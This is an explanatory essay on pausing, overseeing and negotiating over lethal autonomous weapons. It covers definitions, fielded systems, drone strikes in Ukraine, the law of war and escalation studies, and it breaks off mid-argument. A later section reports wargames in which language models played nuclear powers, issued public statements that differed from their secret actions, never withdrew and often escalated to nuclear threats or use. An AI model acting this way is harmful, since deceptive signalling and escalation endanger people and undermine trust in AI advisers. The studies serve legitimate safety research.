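# Managing the Pace of Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Pauses, Human Oversight and Talks with Rivals

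## What autonomous weapons are and where they are in use

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. People load it with a description of what to attack and switch it on, but the machine selects the particular radar, truck or person it hits. Navies have used guns of this kind since the 1970s against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. Computers costing a few hundred dollars can now give cheap attack drones a similar ability. In July 2026, a Russian drone that appears to have selected its own target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

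Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems are often confused with autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone is controlled by a pilot on the ground, who watches the video, chooses the target and fires. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or actions to a person, who decides. Either may contain a great deal of AI, but neither is an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses what to hit, even if automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) can lead that person to choose with little scrutiny. A weapon can also be autonomous with hardly any AI in it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that American military definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

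### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army sends a drone to find a mobile rocket launcher. The drone's camera has to pick out an object from the background (detect). Software or a person then has to work out what the object is, usually by checking whether it matches a stored description of a launcher closely enough (identify). The remaining steps are deciding whether to attack this object, here and now (decide), attacking it (strike), and checking what the weapon hit and whether to try again (assess). Military manuals use longer lists, but these five steps are enough to show where people are involved.

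Human Rights Watch distinguished three degrees of human control in 2012, and most of the debate still uses them. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can stop an attack but need not approve it. A person out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or person searches | Machine searches | Machine searches |
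| Identify | Machine may suggest a match; person checks it | Machine matches; person can watch | Machine matches |
| Decide | Person approves this attack | Machine proceeds unless the person objects | Machine proceeds |
| Strike | Weapon fires after approval | Weapon fires; person may still have time to abort | Weapon fires |
| Assess | Person reviews the result | Person reviews the result | Person finds out later, often by sending something else to look |

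Under the definition used here, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. This surprises people who take "human oversight" to mean that someone must press a button before the weapon attacks.

The table leaves out everything that happens before launch. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting a target is a process with many stages, never a single decision. In NATO practice, political guidance first sets which kinds of target an army may consider. Staff then locate candidates, check the intelligence behind them, confirm that each is lawful to attack, and rank them. With an autonomous weapon, people still choose the category of target, build the profile that the sensor will look for, and set how confident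 a match must be. The machine takes over at the end, when it classifies a particular object as one of those targets. So "the machine decides" is always shorthand, and it is useful to ask which of these tasks a particular weapon's users have handed over to it.

### Why no definition is agreed

The most widely quoted definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, and it does not forbid any of the weapons it covers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although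 officials and world leaders often say it does. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists this supposed requirement among the myths about the directive.

The directive's second category, the semi-autonomous weapon, may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets "groups", and that in theory the word could cover a drone whose computer vision picks out a particular formation. If an operator may select "the vehicles in that wood" and leave the rest to software, a semi-autonomous weapon differs little from an autonomous one.

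Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude nearly everything in service. Some other definitions are broad enough to include land mines. The definition would determine which weapons any future rule covers, so states that already own ship defences or radar-hunting munitions have a reason to care about the wording.

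The 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decide by consensus, have been arguing about that wording for years through a group of governmental experts. The group dropped the verb "identify" from its draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the functions to be listed as one of the most debated issues of a week's meeting. The verb matters because, if a weapon must identify, select and engage by itself to count as an autonomous weapon, a government could give a person a token part in one of the three functions and declare the weapon exempt. Sari would rather go back to "select and engage", with identification understood as part of selecting.

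The group also disagreed about whether a weapon should count as autonomous because its makers designed it to choose targets or because it can. According to the chair's remarks in an automatic United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the group settled on what the weapon can do and did not adopt proposals based on design purpose or primary function. The chair also tried to close the "groups" loophole. People planning an attack have chosen the target if they picked out a particular formation themselves, but if they only named a class of objects and the system works out which members to attack, the system counts as autonomous.

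The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September, according to another United Nations transcript. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target with force" without intervention by a person operating it. The word "lethal" is a little misleading, because under an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon used only to destroy objects could still qualify. This is the closest states have come to a common definition, but they have not agreed what follows when a weapon meets it. The chair called it a "working characterization", and Turkey put on record that it regards the text as descriptive and not as a step towards a binding treaty.

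### What is in the field in late 2026

The best-established autonomous weapons are defensive, and their use is neither secret nor disputed. The American Phalanx gun protects ships by finding, tracking and shooting at incoming missiles on criteria that its crew sets beforehand. Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena do a similar job for tanks, and Israel's Iron Dome can choose targets among incoming rockets. The 2012 text of the US Department of Defense directive shows why governments were comfortable with such weapons. It allowed human-supervised weapons to choose targets when defending crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, but it excluded human beings as targets. A missile flying at a warship is also among the least ambiguous targets in war. The stationary sentry guns in South Korea and Israel are a harder case because they can fire at people.

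Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area in search of a target and destroy themselves in the attack. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, needs no prior intelligence on target locations. It listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb, automates more of the targeting. In one of its modes, it learns beforehand what a type of target looks like, then searches for it with its own camera. The Lieber Institute article treats both as fielded systems, and there is little doubt that they can do what their makers describe, but it is much less clear how often anyone has used them in these modes.

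#### Drones in Ukraine

Most talk of "AI drones" in Ukraine concerns machines that fall short of the definition. It helps to separate three abilities.

Some drones navigate by themselves. Russia has fitted its long-range Geran attack drones with stored images of the ground so they can find their way when Ukraine jams satellite signals, as Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation*. A drone with only this capability flies autonomously to a target that a person has chosen.

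Many more drones can finish an attack by themselves. Jamming may cut the radio link just as a drone nears its target, so the pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment said in August that Ukrainian forces increasingly use such drones, according to a Ukrainian news report (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). Because a person chose the target, these weapons are semi-autonomous in the American sense, provided that the software does not pick a different target if it loses the first behind a tree or a smokescreen. The 2012 American directive barred semi-autonomous drones that lose their link from attacking anything their operator had not already selected. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether a given drone follows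 such a rule.

Drones that choose their own targets are still experimental. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until this summer the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had picked. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing fully autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

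#### Confirmed attacks and claimed ones

Claims that a weapon has selected and killed someone without human approval go back several years, and the evidence for them varies widely. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. This may have been the first autonomous attack on people, but an operator can also control the Kargu-2, and the public record does not establish which mode was used. Reports of an AI-guided Israeli drone swarm over Gaza in May 2021 also leave it unclear whether the attacks were autonomous, since a swarm can coordinate its flight while people approve the strikes.

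A Ukrainian case became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched on a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything they found within a set area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no video link, so nobody saw the attack. Drones with human pilots later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and it was inferred that the quadcopters had killed them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) qualifies the story with "if true" and adds that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous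 systems. Kokhanovskyy may well be right, but he is the only source for the account, and he has a commercial interest in drones.

There is much more evidence about the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage of this drone and others concluded that no pilot took part in the final choice of target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together, and none was transmitting. Each type the specialists examined carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer for robotics. The Russians had not encrypted the module, so the specialists could read its terrain images and the code listing the targets it was trained to attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian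 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station to look for propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and exploded short of them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

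Some caution is needed because nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters did photograph the modules in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the New York Times article does not show the drone that did the killing. It is also uncertain whether that drone counts as autonomous. A person chose the petrol station, and the machine was to choose a tank within it. On the UN chair's reading, the drone was autonomous if the tanks were a class of objects, but not if they were a specific group that the operator had already selected. The Ukrainian description fits a class of objects better, since the software had learned to recognise propane tanks in general, but a Russian lawyer could argue that the operator had selected a specific group.

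By November, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) was citing both the "Terminator" test and the Zaporizhzhia deaths as established events. On the available evidence, an autonomous attack probably caused the Zaporizhzhia deaths, but the "Terminator" test remains unproven.

### The law of war and two kinds of escalation

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight, applies to these weapons as to any others. Three of its principles come up often. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. The duty to check appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to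 the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined.

These rules address people, and they concern a particular attack. Rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone still has to establish that this object is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. An autonomous weapon identifies its target after launch, when no person is involved. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, therefore holds that users must be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. Sari thinks this cannot work, because there is no specific target to judge at activation. He thinks the machine may do some of the checking, provided that its operators can predict how it will do so and account for it afterwards.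 Where it cannot do the checking, it should hand control back or break off the attack, and there is wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

The Red Cross test looks achievable over open sea, where a hostile radar is almost certainly on a warship, but close to impossible over a city. Neither approach would help if the category of target were badly chosen. If the propane tanks at Zaporizhzhia served only civilians, a drone that recognised them perfectly would still have been carrying out an unlawful order.

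Besides the harm it does directly, an unlawful or mistaken strike can escalate a conflict, increasing its intensity or scope. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody intended, as when a ship's gun misidentifies a patrol aircraft as a missile and shoots it down. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how the other will react. For example, a government might send autonomous drones to guard a border, and the neighbour might take them for the first wave of an invasion. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, listed causes of unintended attacks that included human error, malfunctions, lost communications, faulty code and enemy hacking. Autonomous weapons make the two kinds of escalation harder to tell apart because a commander deliberately activates the weapon but does not choose the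 strike that follows, and the rival it hits may not believe the difference matters.

Some governments, scientists and campaigners want to slow the spread of these weapons before something like that happens. They propose pausing the fielding or use of the riskier kinds, for a set time or until the weapons meet stated conditions, and using that time to test the targeting software. They also want people to keep enough control over attacks to understand and answer for them, and rivals to talk early enough to recognise an accident as an accident. Supporters cannot count on a treaty to arrange this soon, because the CCW's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

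## How machine control could start or widen a war

A mistaken strike starts a war only if the other side retaliates, either by choice or through a machine built to respond automatically, and the first side then strikes back. Machine control could make this more likely in several ways. Leaders might have too little time to think. Two automated forces might trigger attacks from each other, or fail to detect that the enemy was trying to de-escalate. Governments might take risks with drones that they would never take with crews, and a nuclear power might fear that fast machines were about to find and destroy its arsenal.

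Nearly all the evidence comes from argument and from wargames, in which people (or, more recently, language models) play through an invented crisis. The evidence is mixed. In some experiments, players showed more restraint after losing a machine than after losing people. Not all the experiments concern weapons, and the most alarming results so far come from language models playing national leaders.

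### Less time to decide

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020), by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, describes how these weapons could start or widen a war. If two nuclear powers are in a crisis and one moves swarms of autonomous weapons towards the front, the other fears a sudden attack that could cripple its forces, so it has a reason to strike first. If fighting has already begun, a side that expects to lose within hours has a reason to use a more powerful weapon, possibly a nuclear one. Once machines on both sides act faster than governments can, governments also have little time to exchange messages or look for a way out.

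Scholars in China and the United States have imagined combat too fast for people to control. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the Chinese scholars call it a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how the prospect of such combat could affect nuclear policy in peacetime. A government that expects to lose quickly may plan to launch its nuclear missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, or may let local commanders launch them without asking the capital. Either policy makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that it was a malfunction, which required time and the authority to doubt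 the machine.

Governments can often decide slowly even when their weapons act quickly. A ship's gun can shoot down the wrong aircraft in seconds, but both governments can still take days to decide what to do next. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation, and the American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A war that is over before anyone notices therefore seems unlikely. But leaders could have less time in a large battle, where thousands of automated strikes could change the situation while they were still discussing an earlier strike.

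The think tank CSIS argues, with some justification, that claims about "flash wars" rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, for example, uses fictional scenarios in which a small American-Chinese clash in the Taiwan Strait leads to a nuclear exchange. So CSIS ran an experiment, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023, it had 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security play the government of "Green State", whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". The organisers randomly split them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government.

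In the opening crisis, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, and over 60% of the players in each combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy with military moves. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. It varied what players knew about the rival's AI and did not compare a rival with AI to a rival without it. With 29 players, only a large effect would have shown up. Purple's moves also followed a script, and the players had time to discuss them, so nobody had to respond to events at machine speed. The game is decent evidence that experienced officials do not panic on hearing that a rival has AI, but it has little bearing on what happens once weapons start firing.

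### Algorithms reacting to each other

Two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies, each set to defend itself, could start firing on each other without anyone on either side wanting it. If one swerved to avoid a fishing net, the other's software might classify the swerve as the start of an attack and open fire. The first boat's software would then correctly detect incoming fire and shoot back. After the original mistake, both systems would have worked as designed. A common comparison is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. A stock exchange can suspend trading when that happens, but no one has the authority to make two rival navies stop firing.

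The danger depends on how often the machines meet and how often a wrong shot gets an automatic reply. Militaries do not publish such figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the boats meet 200 times a year, each side's system wrongly opens fire in one encounter in 1,000, and half of these shots draw an automatic reply. Since either side can make the mistake, a wrong shot occurs in about two encounters in 1,000 and an exchange of fire in about one in 1,000. The chance of getting through all 200 encounters without an exchange is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one exchange in the year. If a person has to approve each reply and stops nine in ten, the yearly chance falls to about 2%.

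| Invented assumptions | Chance of an exchange per encounter | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 encounters a year; half of wrong shots draw an automatic reply | 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 86% |
| As above, but a person stops nine replies in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 18% |
| As above, but the person stops only half of the replies | 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 63% |
| A person stops nine in ten, but there are 2,000 encounters a year | 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 86% |

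The human check greatly reduces the yearly risk here, but either of two ordinary developments would undo that. Supervisors with automation bias might approve half of the wrong replies, as in the third row. Or the boats might become so cheap that the navies buy ten times as many, which would return the yearly risk to its original level.

The arithmetic also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for software. Every boat in a fleet may run the same program, so a bad update could produce a dozen wrong shots in a week and then none for years. The average number of exchanges would be the same, but they would come in clusters, and a government whose boats come under fire in five places at once is much more likely to conclude that someone ordered an attack.

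An exchange of fire between two uncrewed boats is still a long way from war. The risk of escalation also depends on what the automatic reply targets. A defensive gun that shoots down an incoming missile gives the attacker little to avenge, so the chain of events in the example requires a machine that fires at the shooter. Governments may decide not to put such machines where rivals meet. An analysis by Harvard's Belfer Center predicts that American leaders facing a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would limit the risk of escalation by restricting autonomous systems to jobs such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. That is plausible, although a smart mine may itself choose what to attack.

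Encounters between uncrewed craft will become more common whatever the rules on firing. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran a tabletop game about American and Chinese drones, boats and small submarines crowding into the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the resulting report urged Washington to lead in writing rules of the road to keep these craft from colliding. Rivals do not agree on what an uncrewed craft is. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, while the United States insisted it was a vessel with sovereign immunity. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the case to illustrate how forces could cross a rival's threshold without knowing it was there.

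### Missed signals of restraint

Armies sometimes slow their attacks on purpose to show that they are willing to talk. An enemy general may recognise this, or at least suspect it. Laird worries that autonomous weapons built to exploit every tactical opportunity would treat the lull as an opening and press the attack. The side that had held back would take losses and be less likely to try again. Such weapons might also misidentify a show of resolve as preparation for an attack.

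Software that matches radar signals against a library cannot recognise that an enemy is hoping for a ceasefire. This need not always make things worse. The Harpy breaks off when a radar goes silent, whether the crew switched it off out of fear, as a trick or as a gesture of peace. The right built-in rule can restrain even a very simple weapon. The danger is greater with software that plans a whole operation, because its next step depends on how it interprets a lull. CSIS argues that even warning software would tend to predict calm, since wars are rare in the historical data used to train it. That might hold for a system trained to forecast wars, but the data used to train a weapon to recognise tanks does not show how often wars occur.

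Machines may be better at sending signals than at receiving them. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) considers a naval blockade by uncrewed vessels that will attack any foreign craft coming within a set distance. If the vessels reliably do this and the other side knows it, both sides know exactly what will trigger an attack, and no nervous captain can make that uncertain. Sacks judges this the most stable arrangement. It is much less stable if the vessels are unreliable or the approaching fleet does not believe the warning. In the worst case, neither side knows what will happen when a ship comes within the set distance.

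The stable case is hard to reach because a rival will believe in the tripwire only if it has good evidence of how the software behaves, and both Washington and Beijing keep such evidence secret. Even a tripwire that the rival understands perfectly will fire on a ship that is drifting the wrong way because its engine has failed.

### The RAND wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues put several of these ideas into a game, which they described in the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wondered before the game whether robots might just destroy one another without anybody much caring.

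In the wargame, as Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts it, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little. The Americans and Japanese held large exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, but China only watched. China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

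China next tried unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalls. China launched a mass missile attack on the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory, and the American side said that if play had continued it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

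RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems in its game had led to inadvertent escalation. Misunderstanding seems to have contributed at least as much. Nobody on the American side saw the sense in the one-ship blockade, though it was consistent with the Chinese AI's reasoning, and China's attacks on uncrewed craft probably looked safer to China than they did to the allies. The two explanations are compatible, because when a machine acts at once, its owners have no chance to consider how the other side will see the move. But it would be wrong to cite the game as proof that speed alone turns a crisis into a war.

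Players also used autonomy settings to send signals. Switching a system to a more autonomous mode showed resolve because the owner gave up some of its ability to hold back. The allies did this with their missile defences around the Senkakus, but China did not react. This suggests a weakness in the method, since the switch adds danger even if the other side does not notice or care. To make the signal credible, a government has to actually give up some control, and then it cannot easily stop a mistaken shot.

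RAND also compared who made the decisions with who was exposed to attack. The United States and Japan mostly had people making decisions and machines in harm's way, which made escalation less likely and miscalculation less damaging. China mostly had machines making decisions and people in harm's way, which is the worst combination because unexpected moves lead to human deaths. However, the safer arrangement left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

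This game is closer to autonomous weapons than the CSIS experiment is, because uncrewed systems fought in it. But the AI that ordered the strange blockade was a command system, not a weapon. The machines were imaginary and behaved as people in 2020 supposed future machines would. Other players might have let the cargo ship go. A single game can reveal a conceivable path to war and steps that planners had missed, but it cannot show how likely that path is.

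### When no crew is at risk

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains this kind of difference in response.

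Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. In four of the games the aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator drone, and in the other three it was a similar aircraft whose four crew members died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

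All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred condemnation at the United Nations, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. They also joked about it ("Send them a bill for the MQ-1"), while an officer on one of the other teams announced that the gloves were off. One player on a drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," though several worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

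Seven games is very few, and Lin-Greenberg does not base a statistical claim on them. Still, all three teams in the crewed group chose strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. A survey of 158 American officers gave a similar result. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average favoured harsher ones when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot survived.

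Events have sometimes followed the same pattern. When Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than bombing. President Trump remarked at the time that nobody had been in the drone.

These results are the best evidence that replacing people with machines can calm a crisis, but they cover only half of the problem. The aircraft were remotely piloted and unarmed, and they were the targets. No team had to decide what to do about an autonomous weapon that had killed somebody, as the Russian drone probably did at Zaporizhzhia. The players were also all Americans, whose country can replace a lost Predator. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could eventually provoke a bigger response, especially from a state with few drones.

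The same restraint can encourage the other side to attack. If shooting down a drone is unlikely to bring retaliation, a rival has less reason to hold back, as Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame. Similarly, in RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed targets until the allies lost patience and sank a crewed submarine. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because rivals expect retaliation for killing a crew.

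Owners of drones may also be tempted to start a confrontation because they can do so without risking anyone. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation published by RAND, modelled a dispute between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons might make war more attractive by improving the chance of winning, reducing the economic cost, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects was guaranteed. It also found that using robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention, which fits poorly with the popular theory that only the fear of casualties keeps governments peaceful.

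Removing crews seems to make clashes more frequent but each clash less likely to escalate, as *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes. Whether the total danger rises depends on which effect is larger. If drones tripled the number of clashes, each would have to be less than a third as likely to escalate for the total danger to fall. Nobody has good estimates of both effects for remotely piloted drones, let alone for weapons that choose their own targets.

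### Fear of a disarming first strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile trucks and submarines provide it because an enemy cannot find them all at once. Drones that watch the roads day and night, sensors in the narrow waters that submarines must cross, and software that combines the reports in near real time could weaken this protection. If the enemy can also destroy what it finds, the country has a motive to use its missiles before it loses them.

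A country only has to believe that its nuclear forces are vulnerable for the risk of war to rise. "Autonomous systems don't need to kill people to undermine stability," Edward Geist of RAND said in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018). Experts RAND had convened were already worried that better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

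Laird gives an example of inadvertent escalation, in which a conventional campaign could set off this fear. In the scenario, Russia invades the Baltic states around 2030, and NATO uses autonomous swarms to knock out air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as a sensible way to drive out an invader. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same air-defence and command networks, so Moscow may see the attack as the start of a campaign to disarm it.

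Better surveillance can also calm a crisis, and CSIS complains that writers on the subject neglect this. A government that can see that its rival is not mobilising has less reason to mobilise. But the effect depends on what the surveillance reveals. Watching a rival's barracks may reassure a government, while tracking the rival's nuclear submarines will frighten the rival.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less reason it has to take risks with automation, such as removing people from its early-warning system. This implies that the danger is greatest where arsenals are small or badly hidden. The article also points out that people often overrate a technology early on, so a country that fears its forces will be tracked might act years before anyone could track them.

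Software that finds missile trucks and passes their positions to human pilots would frighten the country that owns the trucks as much as autonomous weapons would. A pause that covered only weapons would not restrict such software.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns: six games for each pair of models, and one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public statement and a secret action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive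 one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

No model gave way or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), Payne says that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes short of an all-out attack, and that 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear war. But elsewhere the announcement gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and it describes actual tactical use as less common than threats.

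Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a good deal. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but when the scenario set a time limit, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games. This result is relevant to the worry about lost decision time. It also means that a model that passes a safety test in one scenario may behave quite differently in another.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such exercises as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a method for studying human judgement, so a game between language models provides data about language models and very little about how people would conduct a nuclear crisis. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because language models learn from published writing, and the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with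 much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts only in private meetings, which the models' training data doesn't cover.

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from how the games are designed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the result was nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could make any move instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot say which difference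 from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out. Until then, the 95% figure is best treated as a result about the particular models and game that produced it.

The tendency to escalate may also be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested had escalated. A small language model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had a score, from −2 for peace-making to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 at the model's most random setting. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and the model took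 no nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

It is encouraging that an instruction of under 50 words can have such a large effect. But the countries still became more aggressive over the fortnight. The scoring also ignored whether they achieved their aims, so the results don't show whether they were being prudent or giving in. The experiment tested only one small model, with ten runs per setting. A rival could just as easily write an instruction that made its own model more aggressive.

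All of this concerns machines that advise leaders or stand in for them. The models in these games chose national policy from written descriptions and did not have to interpret sensor data or decide whether a blip was a missile. Banning only one kind of system would leave the risk from the other, since an AI adviser could still recommend escalation or an autonomous patrol boat could still fire at a fishing vessel. The remedies also differ. An instruction to reflect on de-escalation would not work on a drone's image-recognition software. The nearest equivalent is to require a more confident match before the drone attacks, which makes wrong shots rarer but lets more real targets go.

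## Deciding whether to slow down

A government that takes these dangers seriously still has to decide whether waiting would reduce them. It could field autonomous weapons now and correct the faults as they appear, or it could pause and look for the faults first. The argument for a pause has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Early use is the most error-prone, because the software is immature and the people using it do not yet know its limits.
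2. Errors can escalate a conflict.
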